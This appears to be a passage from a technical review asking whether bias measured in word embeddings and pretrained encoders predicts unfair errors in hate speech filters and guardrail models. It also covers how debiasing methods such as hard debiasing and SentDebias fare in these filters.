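With the unmodified English fastText embedding, the hate speech filter's precision was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. Both embeddings were trained on tweets, and the labelled data and classifier design were the same, so the choice of embedding algorithm appears to have reversed the direction of the gap. Recall was 6 points lower for hate aimed at men with both embeddings.

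This is evidence that encoders affect how a filter treats different groups, but WEAT scores did not predict the effect. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that embeddings with quite different WEAT scores led to nearly the same gap in recall.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that fastText was harder to predict because it builds each word from fragments. The vector for "childish" contains pieces that also occur in many unrelated words, so changing the training text has side effects on those words. Modern encoders split words into fragments too, and they argue that the extra complexity is unlikely to make embedding bias a better predictor of classifier bias. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only static vectors.

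### Did the two metrics measure the same bias?

The English WEAT lists in these experiments tested how strongly men and women were associated with careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts. An association between men and algebra has no obvious bearing on whether a filter misses hate speech against women. In the terms used above, the lists set g in a direction largely unrelated to the filter's w.

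Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, raised this objection and repeated the English experiments with matching word lists. For coreference they took the stereotypically male and female jobs from WinoBias itself, along with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech they searched the labelled tweets for words that are unusually common in one category, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

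PMI = log₂ (frequency of the word in the category / frequency of the word overall)

A word that makes up 0.4% of the words in hateful tweets but 0.1% of words overall would score log₂ 4 = 2. Katô and Miyao took the 40 highest-scoring words in each category, ignored words that appeared in fewer than ten tweets, and chose the final lists by hand. They also added a racial comparison between tweets that a dialect model classed as white-sounding and tweets it classed as African-American-sounding.

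They then created 45 embeddings of varying bias, more than twice as many data points as in the earlier work, and calculated rank correlations between WEAT and the classifier's bias. A value of 1 would mean that both measures put the embeddings in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The ranges in the table cover word2vec and fastText.

| Gap in the classifier | WEAT with standard lists | WEAT with matching lists |
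|---|---|---|
| Coreference, all measures | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech by gender of target, precision | −0.25 to −0.03 | −0.14 to −0.11 |
| Hate speech by gender of target, recall | −0.15 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech by racial dialect, precision | −0.17 to −0.03 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech by racial dialect, recall | 0.02 to 0.08 | −0.20 to −0.13 |

The objection was clearly right for coreference, where there was no correlation until the lists were matched and a strong one afterward. The correlation for RNSB, the sentiment-based metric from Sweeney and Najafian, also improved, but only to between 0.56 and 0.67.

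Matching the lists hardly helped for hate speech. Katô and Miyao calculated 12 correlations with WEAT and matching lists, including those for F1. Only the strongest, 0.33, was statistically significant, and it corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in rank.

There may still be a weak relationship. An embedding that ties African-American-sounding words to hateful ones should make a filter flag more of that group's tweets. This would lower precision for the group, because more flags would be wrong, and raise recall, because the filter would miss less real hate. The gender lists pair hateful words with male terms, so they should produce the reverse pattern. All eight correlations of precision and recall with bias measured on matching lists have the predicted sign, but they are small and not independent, so they are weak evidence at most. F1 is poorly suited to detecting this effect because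 it combines precision and recall, whose opposite changes can offset each other.

Katô and Miyao could not establish why the two tasks differ, but they have a plausible hypothesis. A coreference system has to link one word, such as "he", to another, such as "physician", and WEAT measures that kind of link. Whether a tweet is hateful, however, depends on more than the presence of a hateful word.

The choice of data matters similarly in RoBERTa, a modern encoder. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) studied RoBERTa models trained to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. Some were trained on ordinary data, some on data balanced between men and women, and some on data without words such as "he" and "she". The paper's intrinsic metric, compression, measures how easily a small model can predict gender from the encoder's internal vectors.

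Compression measured on the biographies explained more than half of the variation in one measure of the classifiers' bias (r² = 0.567), but almost none when measured on WinoBias sentences (r² = 0.025). Only the text used for this intrinsic metric changed, while the models and the classifiers' errors stayed the same. The other bias measures for this task followed the same pattern.

These models had already learned the task when the researchers measured them, so the high correlation does not show that a developer could have picked the fairest encoder before training. Occupation prediction is also very different from moderation.

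### Extrinsic metrics can mislead too

A correlation can also fail because the measure of the classifier's bias is unreliable. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is especially unreliable because it depends on what share of the test set is hateful. Suppose a filter catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whichever group the posts are about. If half of the posts about one group are hateful, 94% of the flags on those posts are correct. If a tenth of the posts about another group are hateful, only 64% of the flags are correct. Precision differs by 30 points even though the filter catches hateful posts and wrongly flags harmless ones at the same rates for both groups.

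Orgad and Belinkov measured the gap in precision between men and women for each occupation, then correlated the gaps with the share of women in each occupation in the training data. For the same model, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a version with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The correlations for the other two metrics changed little, from 0.78 to 0.75 for true positive rate (recall) and from 0.61 to 0.57 for false positive rate.

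This qualifies the precision results for hate speech, because the sizes of the gaps (10 points and 4) may partly reflect how much hate against men and women the test set contained. It does not explain why fastText and word2vec gave gaps in opposite directions, since both filters were tested on the same tweets.

### Associations with profanity

Career stereotypes seem poorly suited to predicting moderation errors, so a metric built on offensive language might work better. *Thesis Distillation* (Elsafoury, 2023) defines systematic offensive stereotyping (SOS) bias as an association in embeddings between profanity and marginalised groups. For static embeddings, the metric is the cosine similarity between swear words and inoffensive words for a group, such as "woman" or "lesbian", rescaled so that scores can be compared.

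All 15 static embeddings in the study had SOS bias, and it was significantly stronger for marginalised groups. The group with the highest score varied between embeddings. For word2vec it was LGBTQ people, at 0.475, compared with 0.293 for women. For an embedding trained on posts from the forums 4chan and 8chan, it was women, at 0.880.

In these embeddings, the SOS scores correlated negatively with scores for gender and racial bias from WEAT, RNSB and two other metrics. A developer who ranked encoders by SOS could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who used any of the other four.

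Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, extended the idea to three contextual models, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. The test uses 1,638 pairs of sentences, one insulting and one kind, such as "You are a dumb" and "You are a friendly", each followed by the same identity word. For each pair, it estimates the probability the model assigns to the shared words given the insult and given the compliment. The SOS score is the share of pairs in which that probability is higher with the insult, so 0.5 means no preference.

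BERT scored 0.682 for words describing disability and 0.580 for marginalised racial groups, compared with 0.501 for words such as "white" and "European". For religion and sexual orientation, however, most of the models scored higher for the majority group, perhaps because they associate any mention of these subjects with profanity. None of the differences between marginalised and other groups was statistically significant.

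Elsafoury then trained all three models to detect hate speech, compared their F1 scores with their SOS scores, and found no consistent relationship. For race, the correlation was 0.477 on one dataset of comments and −0.945 on another. These correlations are weak evidence because, with only three models, even a correlation of 0.99 would not be statistically significant. The −0.945 correlation is also based on F1 scores that differ by no more than 0.003.

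F1 is the wrong measure for this purpose because it does not compare groups. For example, Elsafoury reports that static embeddings trained on Urban Dictionary, Twitter and the two forums detected hate speech better than those trained on Wikipedia and news. An encoder probably has to be trained on slurs to recognise them, and text that contains many slurs also contains a lot of prejudice.

Comparing SOS scores with gaps between groups is more informative. The table shows the SOS score for the marginalised groups and, on a large set of online comments, the absolute difference in false positive rate between those groups and other groups.

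| Model | Race: SOS | Race: gap | Gender: SOS | Gender: gap | Religion: SOS | Religion: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.580 | 0.015 | 0.476 | 0.008 | 0.523 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT | 0.542 | 0.008 | 0.448 | 0.006 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| RoBERTa | 0.519 | 0.003 | 0.517 | 0.004 | 0.561 | 0.021 |

For race, the models rank in the same order by SOS score as by gap. For gender, the model with the highest SOS score has the smallest gap. For religion, the model with the highest score also has the largest gap, but the other two are in reverse order. Elsafoury finds a positive correlation overall and concludes that SOS bias affects fairness, but acknowledges that the paper's correlations are not statistically significant. The gaps are also small; the largest is about two percentage points.

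Other metrics produced different results for the same three models. CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to similar ones without the stereotype, correlated positively with every measure of unfairness. SEAT, a version of WEAT that places the words in bland sentences such as "This is a woman", correlated negatively with all of them. A researcher could easily pick the metric that predicted unfairness after seeing the results. Elsafoury also found that the data used to train the final classifier influenced fairness more than bias from pretraining did, which is another reason to expect only a weak link between embedding bias and classifier bias.

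### When the same stereotype reaches the annotators

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) did find a relationship between stereotypes in an embedding and errors in a hate speech classifier. It uses a social psychology theory that people judge groups by warmth (are they friendly?) and competence (are they capable?). A group's score for each trait is the average cosine similarity between the group's GloVe vector and the vectors of about 190 dictionary words for that trait.

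They then trained a BERT classifier 100 times on different subsets of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, and counted its errors on the remaining posts. The classifier made more false positives and more false negatives for groups with lower warmth and competence scores. In the statistical model, each additional point of competence was associated with 20.3% fewer false positives and 9.8% fewer false negatives. For warmth, the figures were 8.4% and 3.6%.

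If a point is a full unit of cosine similarity, the effect would be small in practice. The highest competence score for any group word was 0.22, for "man", so real differences between groups would correspond to changes of only a few percent. The classifier was also weak, with an average F1 of 48%.

More importantly, the stereotype scores that predicted the errors came from GloVe, but the classifier was a fine-tuned BERT, which does not use GloVe. GloVe may simply reflect stereotypes common in English text, and these could have reached the classifier through BERT's pretraining or the people who labelled the posts.

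There is direct evidence that bias can enter through the labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups and then label 56 posts that mentioned them. Each additional point in a group's perceived competence, on a scale of 1 to 8, was associated with 3% more hate labels for posts about that group. The trained annotators of the Gab collection disagreed more about posts mentioning groups whose names are further from words for warmth and competence in GloVe.

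The errors fit noisy labels better than a simple shift in the embedding. If an encoder moved every mention of a group towards hostility, a filter would produce more false positives but fewer false negatives, whereas here both increased. This is not conclusive, because the analysis counted errors relative to all posts that mention a group. Posts about less "competent" groups were also more likely to carry a hate label, which created more opportunities for false negatives.

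An intrinsic bias score can therefore predict a classifier's errors even when the encoder did not cause them. A developer who replaced the encoder but kept the same biased labels might see little improvement.

### What an intrinsic score can warn of

Newer research has not settled the question. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence on language models as mixed: some studies that fine-tuned the model found weak correlations, and some that only changed its prompt found stronger ones. Its own experiments concern decisions based on tabular data. For image-text encoders, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) relates intrinsic bias to how well an encoder performs other tasks, not to how fairly it treats groups. None of these works tests a frozen sentence encoder with a small safety head, which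 is the design of the Singapore filter. An intrinsic score should be most likely to be useful in that design.

A high bias score is still a good reason to test a filter on the group concerned. It shows that the encoder contains an association that a classifier head could use, and it takes very little work to obtain. The score is a more credible warning when the test words or sentences come from the kind of text the filter will process. A score from generic lists of careers and school subjects is very weak evidence about moderation.

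A low bias score for an embedding does not mean the classifier will be unbiased. Even in coreference, where WEAT worked best, Katô and Miyao found that an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still led to a gap of about 0.1 in F1. The classifier head can also learn bias from skewed labels, which the embedding's score does not measure.

A developer also cannot use the WEAT score to estimate how many posts a filter will wrongly flag, because that number depends on the trained head and its threshold, and neither exists yet when the developer is choosing an encoder. Picking the encoder with the lowest WEAT score is therefore a poor method. If there is time to compare only two encoders, training a small head on each and counting the errors by group would be far more informative.

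## Does removing bias from the embedding make the classifier fairer?

Comparing classifiers built on two different encoders shows which classifier makes fewer errors for a group, but it can't show that bias in the embeddings caused those errors, because the encoders also differ in size, design and training text. Researchers can test this more directly with a single encoder by removing an association from its embeddings, retraining the classifier on the same labelled data, and checking whether the gap in error rates between groups shrinks.

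*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that identity terms RoBERTa linked more strongly with negative words also tended to get more false positives from a toxicity classifier (a correlation of 0.59). This correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment because pretraining text and labelled data can share the same prejudices, as with the GloVe stereotype scores. Changing the encoder while keeping the labelled comments the same helps to show which of the two caused the false positives.

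A failed intervention is harder to interpret. If the gap stays the same, the encoder may not have caused it, the intervention may have hidden the association without deleting it, or the classifier may have relearned the association from the labels.

### Hard and soft debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced hard debiasing for static word vectors in 2016. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, describe its three steps for gender:

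1. Find the bias direction. The method takes word pairs such as "he" and "she" and subtracts each pair's average from both words, which leaves only what distinguishes them. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction g along which these remainders vary most. For race, researchers often keep several directions, which together form a bias subspace.
2. Remove that direction from neutral words such as "nurse". If g has length 1, the new vector is w − (w · g) g, rescaled to length 1.
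3. Equalise the identity terms. The method gives "he" and "she" the same vector apart from gender components of equal size and opposite sign, so that every neutral word is equally similar to both.

In an invented example, the second number in each vector represents gender, and "nurse" is (0.8, 0.6), "she" is (0.6, 0.8) and "he" is (0.8, −0.6). "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0.28 with "he". The second step changes "nurse" to (1, 0). The third changes "she" to (0.7, 0.71) and "he" to (0.7, −0.71), so "nurse" now has a similarity of 0.70 with both.

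Soft debiasing uses the same directions but only shrinks the neutral words' components along them. In the example, it might reduce the gender component of "nurse" from 0.6 to 0.2. Raising a setting called λ removes more bias but also distorts other relationships between words more.

In theory, hard debiasing should stop the encoder from making a linear filter treat two groups' names differently. Suppose the filter averages hard-debiased word vectors, and none of its training texts names either group. Those texts then contain only neutral words, which have no component along the bias direction d, so the filter's weight vector w has none either. Swapping one group's name for the other's moves the embedding only along d, and since w · d = 0, the swap doesn't change the filter's score.

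This protection fails when one group appears mostly in abusive training texts, because hard debiasing leaves the words for the two groups as easy to tell apart as before. In the example, the distance between "she" and "he" was 1.41 before debiasing and 1.43 afterwards.

### How debiasing can widen the gap

Prost and colleagues found that hard debiasing can make this problem worse. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, to recognise 28 occupations from 397,340 online biographies, using frozen GloVe vectors. They measured bias as the gap between the shares of men and women whose occupation the network recognised, averaged over the occupations. They also trained a small classifier to predict each person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography.

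| Input to the network | Accuracy on occupations | Gap between men and women | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| Original vectors, gendered words deleted from the text | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| Strong debiasing | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

About 95% of the words in a biography are gender-neutral, but the original vector for each has a slight masculine or feminine component. Prost and colleagues suggest that these components are noise that partly masks the clear signal from words such as "he" and "she". Hard debiasing removes the noise and keeps the signal, which would explain why the network learned more about gender and the gap grew.

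The proposed remedy, strong debiasing, treats every word as gender-neutral, including "he" and "she", which end up with identical vectors. It narrowed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but other words still carried some information about gender. The gender classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common gender.

Debiasing could do more harm to a hate speech filter, because the filter needs some information about groups. If strong debiasing gave "Black" and "white" the same vector, the filter couldn't learn that a stereotype insults one group but is meaningless when applied to the other, so it would probably miss more implicit hate.

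### Debiased embeddings in a hate speech filter

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, tested hard and soft debiasing on word2vec, fastText and GloVe vectors. They debiased each set of vectors for gender and separately for race, then trained a bidirectional recurrent network to predict hate speech labels from each version. They froze the embedding layer so that training could not undo the debiasing.

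The study used two datasets because measuring author bias and target bias requires different information. One contains 83,077 tweets, 37% of them hateful, along with each author's gender and race. The tweets are split almost evenly between men and women and between white and non-white authors. The other contains 44,671 posts, 56% of them offensive, along with the groups they target.

Debiasing did not always make even the embeddings fairer. Soft debiasing word2vec for gender weakened associations between gendered and neutral words, moving the score for these associations from 0.813 to 0.896, where 1 is fair. But it also strengthened stereotyped analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", moving the analogy score from 0.147 to 0.212, where 0 is fair.

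The original filters also showed little author bias. Only the GloVe filter wrongly flagged women's posts more often than men's, and the difference was not statistically significant. None wrongly flagged non-white authors' posts more often than white authors' posts. Debiasing had mixed results. Sun and colleagues write that hard debiasing reduced false positives for women relative to men, but their coefficients show relative increases with word2vec and fastText and practically no change with GloVe. They conclude that debiasing the embeddings cannot effectively reduce author bias.

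They report limited success for target bias. The table shows how debiasing changed the filters' tendency to miss hateful posts about each group, relative to posts about men or white people. The numbers are changes in log-odds, so 0.7 means the odds of a miss roughly doubled relative to the comparison group, and a negative number means they fell relative to that group.

| Embedding and method | Women | Black people | Asian people |
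|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, hard | 0.68 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| word2vec, soft | 0.70 | −0.29 | −0.41 |
| fastText, hard | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| fastText, soft | −0.10 | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| GloVe, hard | −0.09 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| GloVe, soft | −0.04 | −1.20 | −0.59 |

Only two of the 18 changes in the table are statistically significant (p = 0.041 and 0.042), and both are increases in missed hate against women. About one in 18 would reach that level by chance. All six changes for race under soft debiasing are negative, which looks promising, but the racial comparisons are especially uncertain because the data contain only 660 labels for white targets, against 38,880 for Black ones. With 15% of the data in the test set, only about 100 labels for white targets would be available for comparison.

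Sun and colleagues then used regressions to test whether fairer embedding scores were associated with fewer misses for each group. They found no significant association for author bias. For target bias they found several, some with p-values below 0.001, and they call the embedding metrics reliable predictors of it. However, they compared only nine embedding variants for gender and nine for race, made up of three embeddings, each in its original, hard-debiased and soft-debiased form. Testing on thousands of posts can make a coefficient statistically significant, but it doesn't increase the number of embeddings compared. The regressions also mix the effect of debiasing with the other differences between word2vec, fastText and GloVe.

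Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that changing the embeddings changes which posts a hate speech filter flags. After soft debiasing, for example, the word2vec filter's score for the offensive post "Well that's ok-you're a girl" rose from 0.16 to 0.69. But Sun and colleagues picked such posts because their scores had shifted the most, and the average effects on groups are too uncertain to show that removing bias from the embedding reliably removes it from the labels. Their claim in the abstract that the findings highlight how embedding bias propagates into hate speech detection is therefore too strong.

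### Fine-tuned encoders

Steed and colleagues tested whether bias in a pretrained model survives fine-tuning of the whole model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks: classifying more than 400,000 biographies, with the pronouns removed, into 28 occupations, and detecting toxicity in almost 130,000 Wikipedia discussion comments. For toxicity, they compared false positive rates for comments containing each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

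Before fine-tuning, they altered the model in several ways. They added random noise to its word embeddings, replaced all its pretrained weights with random ones, or applied SentDebias, which extends the removal step of hard debiasing to contextual encoders. If v₁ to vₖ are the bias directions, SentDebias changes an embedding h to

h′ = h − γ Σ (h · vⱼ) vⱼ

The usual setting, γ = 1, removes the bias component completely. Steed and colleagues tried values from −50 to 50, so they could also add bias or subtract more than the whole component.

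None of this changed the occupation classifier's bias much. It recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones whatever the value of γ. Even the model with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the ordinary pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93. On toxicity, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew. The toxicity regressions include no models debiased with SentDebias, so they are better evidence about the effects of damaging an encoder than about the effects of debiasing it.

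The fine-tuning data explained the gaps better than bias in the pretrained model did. A one-standard-deviation increase in RoBERTa's negative associations with an identity term corresponded to a 3.7% higher false positive rate. A 10% increase in how often the term appeared in toxic comments corresponded to a 6.3% higher rate. In the occupation task, the share of women in each occupation's training biographies explained almost all of the bias.

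These regressions show only correlations, and changing the data did not have the effect they would suggest. Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation left the pattern of gaps almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.94. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing changes how often a group appears but not what the sentences say about it.

In their most informative experiment, they trained the toxicity classifier only on comments without identity terms. The table shows how closely this classifier's pattern of bias across the 50 terms matched the ordinary classifier's, where 1 would be a perfect match.

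| | Training comments mention the groups | No training comment mentions the groups |
|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when Steed and colleagues removed both sources. The pretrained model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and they suspect it learned this from pejorative uses in its pretraining text. This is strong evidence that an encoder can bias a safety label even when the group never appears in the labelled data.

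It also explains why many interventions seem to fail. If either the encoder or the labels can produce similar bias, removing it from only one changes little. However, the correlations measure how similar the patterns of errors are, not how large the errors are. The model without pretraining was also a poor classifier, with 67% accuracy against 94% for the pretrained model.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) tested seven encoders and three debiasing methods in *Debiasing isn't enough!* and found that debiased models gradually relearned social biases during fine-tuning. They traced these biases to both the content and the labels of the training examples.

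*On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan, 2023) compared debiasing the encoder with changing the training data, using about 400,000 online comments. For religion, applying SentDebias before fine-tuning raised the gap in false positive rates from 0.010 to 0.019 with ALBERT and from 0.008 to 0.015 with BERT, and hardly changed it with RoBERTa. Adding copies of the training comments with the group swapped, so that each religion appeared in the same sentences, lowered the gap to 0.002 or less in all three models.

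Swapping groups in the data therefore looks more effective, although for race it raised RoBERTa's gap from 0.003 to 0.018. Elsafoury and colleagues also built their test set with the same word swaps, which favours a model trained on them. Applying SentDebias after fine-tuning was worse still, leaving the classifiers little better than chance.

### When mitigation does carry over

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset while reducing the model's bias. They then replaced the classifier head and fine-tuned the model on another dataset without further mitigation.

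One method penalises the model whenever removing a group's name from a text changes the prediction. The other trains a second classifier to guess a sensitive attribute, such as dialect, from the encoder's output, while training the encoder to make that classifier fail. Both are applied while the model trains on a real classification task, whereas hard debiasing edits the vectors according to a word list.

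The table shows false positive rates on text that Jin and colleagues treat as harmless. The two hate speech classifiers were tested on New York Times sentences that name a group, and the tweet classifier was tested on tweets in African American English.

| Final classifier | Ordinary fine-tuning | Earlier training on another dataset | Earlier training with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | 27.9% | 33.3% | 24.7% |
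| Hate speech on Stormfront | 26.9% | 23.0% | 18.8% |
| Toxic tweets | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.8% |

The middle column of results matters because additional training data can reduce bias on its own. On Stormfront, the additional data accounts for about half of the improvement. Mitigation still helped in all three cases, although the results for Gab varied by several points between runs.

Earlier mitigation did not always reduce bias in the final task. On pronoun resolution, the model with earlier mitigation was more biased than one without any earlier training. Combining mitigation for several biases worked with some datasets but not others. Reducing bias directly in the final task, when possible, was usually more effective. On artificial test sentences about identity groups, direct mitigation lowered the Gab classifier's bias score from 20.0 to 4.2, while earlier mitigation lowered it only to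 12.2. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a recent review, overlooks these exceptions when it cites Jin and colleagues and describes the transfer of mitigation as known.

Freezing the encoder after mitigation does not reliably preserve the benefit. Jin and colleagues found that it cut the Gab classifier's false positives on the newspaper sentences from 24.7% to 15.6%, but raised the Stormfront classifier's from 18.8% to 35.4%. On the African American English tweets, false positives rose from 18.8% to 35.2%. The researchers suspect that a frozen encoder makes the new head rely on simple clues, including misleading ones.

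These results conflict less with those of Steed and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Jin and colleagues changed the encoder using labelled data close to the final task. Steed and colleagues see their own results as broadly consistent with this work, since both sets of results imply that fine-tuning can overwrite some of the bias from pretraining.

### Gender bias in film reviews

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, disagree more directly, concluding that the bias in their classifiers came from the public models rather than the task data. They fine-tuned seven models from the BERT family to rate film reviews as positive or negative, with nine versions of the training process for each, which produced 63 classifiers. They then made a male and a female version of every test review and measured the average difference between the two versions' scores.

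Of the 63 classifiers, 57 showed a highly significant difference, with 41 favouring the male versions and 16 the female ones. Removing gendered words from the training reviews did not eliminate the bias. As in the experiment with deleted identity terms, this suggests that the bias comes from the encoder. ALBERT models were about twice as biased as BERT and RoBERTa models, and larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones of the same type.

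However, Jentzsch and Turan's results don't rule out an influence from the task data. They report that balancing the training data, by including a male and a female version of each review, had no considerable effect, but it reduced the average difference for the smaller RoBERTa model from 0.0016–0.0020 to 0.0002 or less. It did not help some other models.

The differences are also tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average absolute change in a review's score ranged from about 0.002 to 0.017. Such shifts would rarely change a label, but with thousands of reviews they can still be highly statistically significant. Because the seven models differ in many ways besides gender bias, comparing them does not isolate its effect. Jentzsch and Turan propose repeating the experiment with debiased BERT models, which would be a better test.

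### Newer language models

In some newer experiments, bias carried over more strongly when developers adapted a model with a prompt instead of changing its weights. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied pronoun resolution in Llama, Falcon and Mistral models in *Bias after Prompting*. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". The pattern across occupations was almost the same with and without a task prompt (correlations of at least 0.94).

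A high correlation is less surprising here because the weights, sentences and bias measure were the same each time. The amount of bias can also change even when the correlation is high. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a simple prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) comes closer to testing an intervention. It learns a change to a base model's weights that reduces stereotyping, then applies the same change to a version already trained to follow instructions. This strongly reduced bias in Llama and Mistral. The paper infers that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base would also be essentially unbiased. But the experiment measured stereotypes in language models rather than fairness in classifiers, and the toxicity results above show that fine-tuning on skewed labels can bring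 bias back.

Researchers can also change the pretraining text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small language models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' measured bias, while removing the same number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias only slightly. These results are good evidence about where a model's associations come from, but not about the errors of a classifier built on that model.

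### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict partly because the tasks differ. In toxicity data, some groups appear in abusive text much more often than others, so a classifier can relearn the bias from the labels after it has been removed from the encoder. In film reviews, a reviewer's use of "he" or "she" probably has little to do with whether the film is good. The classifier would then learn little about gender from the reviews, and a larger share of its remaining bias would come from pretraining.

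The metrics also differ. The average difference between paired scores can reveal a shift of 0.002 that changes almost no labels. The gap in false positive rates changes only when scores cross the threshold, so it can miss a small effect from the encoder. Gaps in error rates are closer to what matters to the people whose posts a filter removes.

Fine-tuning lets a model relearn a bias, as Kaneko and colleagues observed, but this only partly explains why debiasing an embedding can fail to make the classifier fairer. Prost and colleagues and Sun and colleagues froze their embeddings and still got mixed or worse results. Even when the embedding is frozen, the classifier head can learn bias from skewed labels.

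In the occupation experiments of *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), debiasing the encoder alone did not significantly narrow the gap between men and women. Changing the training data helped much more, and swapping gendered words in both the pretraining data and the task data worked best. A developer who can change the labelled data should therefore do that first, and may gain more by also debiasing the encoder.

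## Do current guardrail models treat groups differently, and is the encoder the cause?

Audits of current moderation systems find differences between groups, but most can't show whether the pretrained model, the training labels or the test set produced them. The debiasing experiments used encoders such as RoBERTa and word2vec, which researchers can edit before they train a classifier. Platforms are moving to systems whose components are harder to separate. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes the retirement of Perspective API as part of a wider shift to moderation by language models, with Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation among the successors.

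### Where the embedding is in a guardrail

Most guardrail models still generate their verdicts as text, as the original Llama Guard did. Na lists Llama Guard 3, Aegis, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian among Llama Guard's descendants. The alternatives are small fine-tuned encoders, such as LeanGuard, and heads trained on a language model's hidden states.

The algebra of the linear head still applies to a guardrail that writes its verdict. Suppose the verdict is a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". The model has an output vector for each word and compares both with h, its hidden state just before it writes the verdict. The log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe" are

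s = (u_unsafe − u_safe) · h

Here, w is the difference between the two output vectors. An identity swap that changes h by d still changes the score by w · d.

But h reflects instruction training and training on safety labels, not just pretraining, and it also depends on the safety policy in the prompt. It may largely encode the verdict itself, in which case a difference in h between two groups may show only that the verdicts differ, not why.

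Na studied a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that the verdict can be settled well before the model writes it. Na trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at the verdict, then applied it to hidden states from earlier in the reasoning. It classified those earlier states as harmful with almost the same confidence. Regenerating the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. To attribute a bias to pretraining, a researcher would still have to show that an association in the original base model caused the later verdict.

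### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four general-purpose language models prompted to detect hate speech. None is a dedicated guardrail model, but researchers and platforms use general-purpose models to label text. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a public test suite. It contains 421 templates, each with versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. 325 of the templates are hateful and 96 are harmless.

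Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group. For every template, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from the group's own error, then averaged the differences across templates. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it names women, that template contributes 1 to the average for women. If the model also misses it for three other groups, the template contributes 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

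The table shows the excess in missed hate in percentage points. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless sentences passed.

| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Excess for women | Excess for immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

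The excess for women is statistically distinguishable from zero for every model except MiniMax, while the excess for immigrants is distinguishable from zero only for Hy4. These differences don't show up in overall accuracy, which is nearly the same for Hy4 and MiniMax.

Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave. Hy4 labelled "I have so much disdain for these women" harmless, calling it personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. The same contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the version about women. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so they don't establish the cause of the inconsistency.

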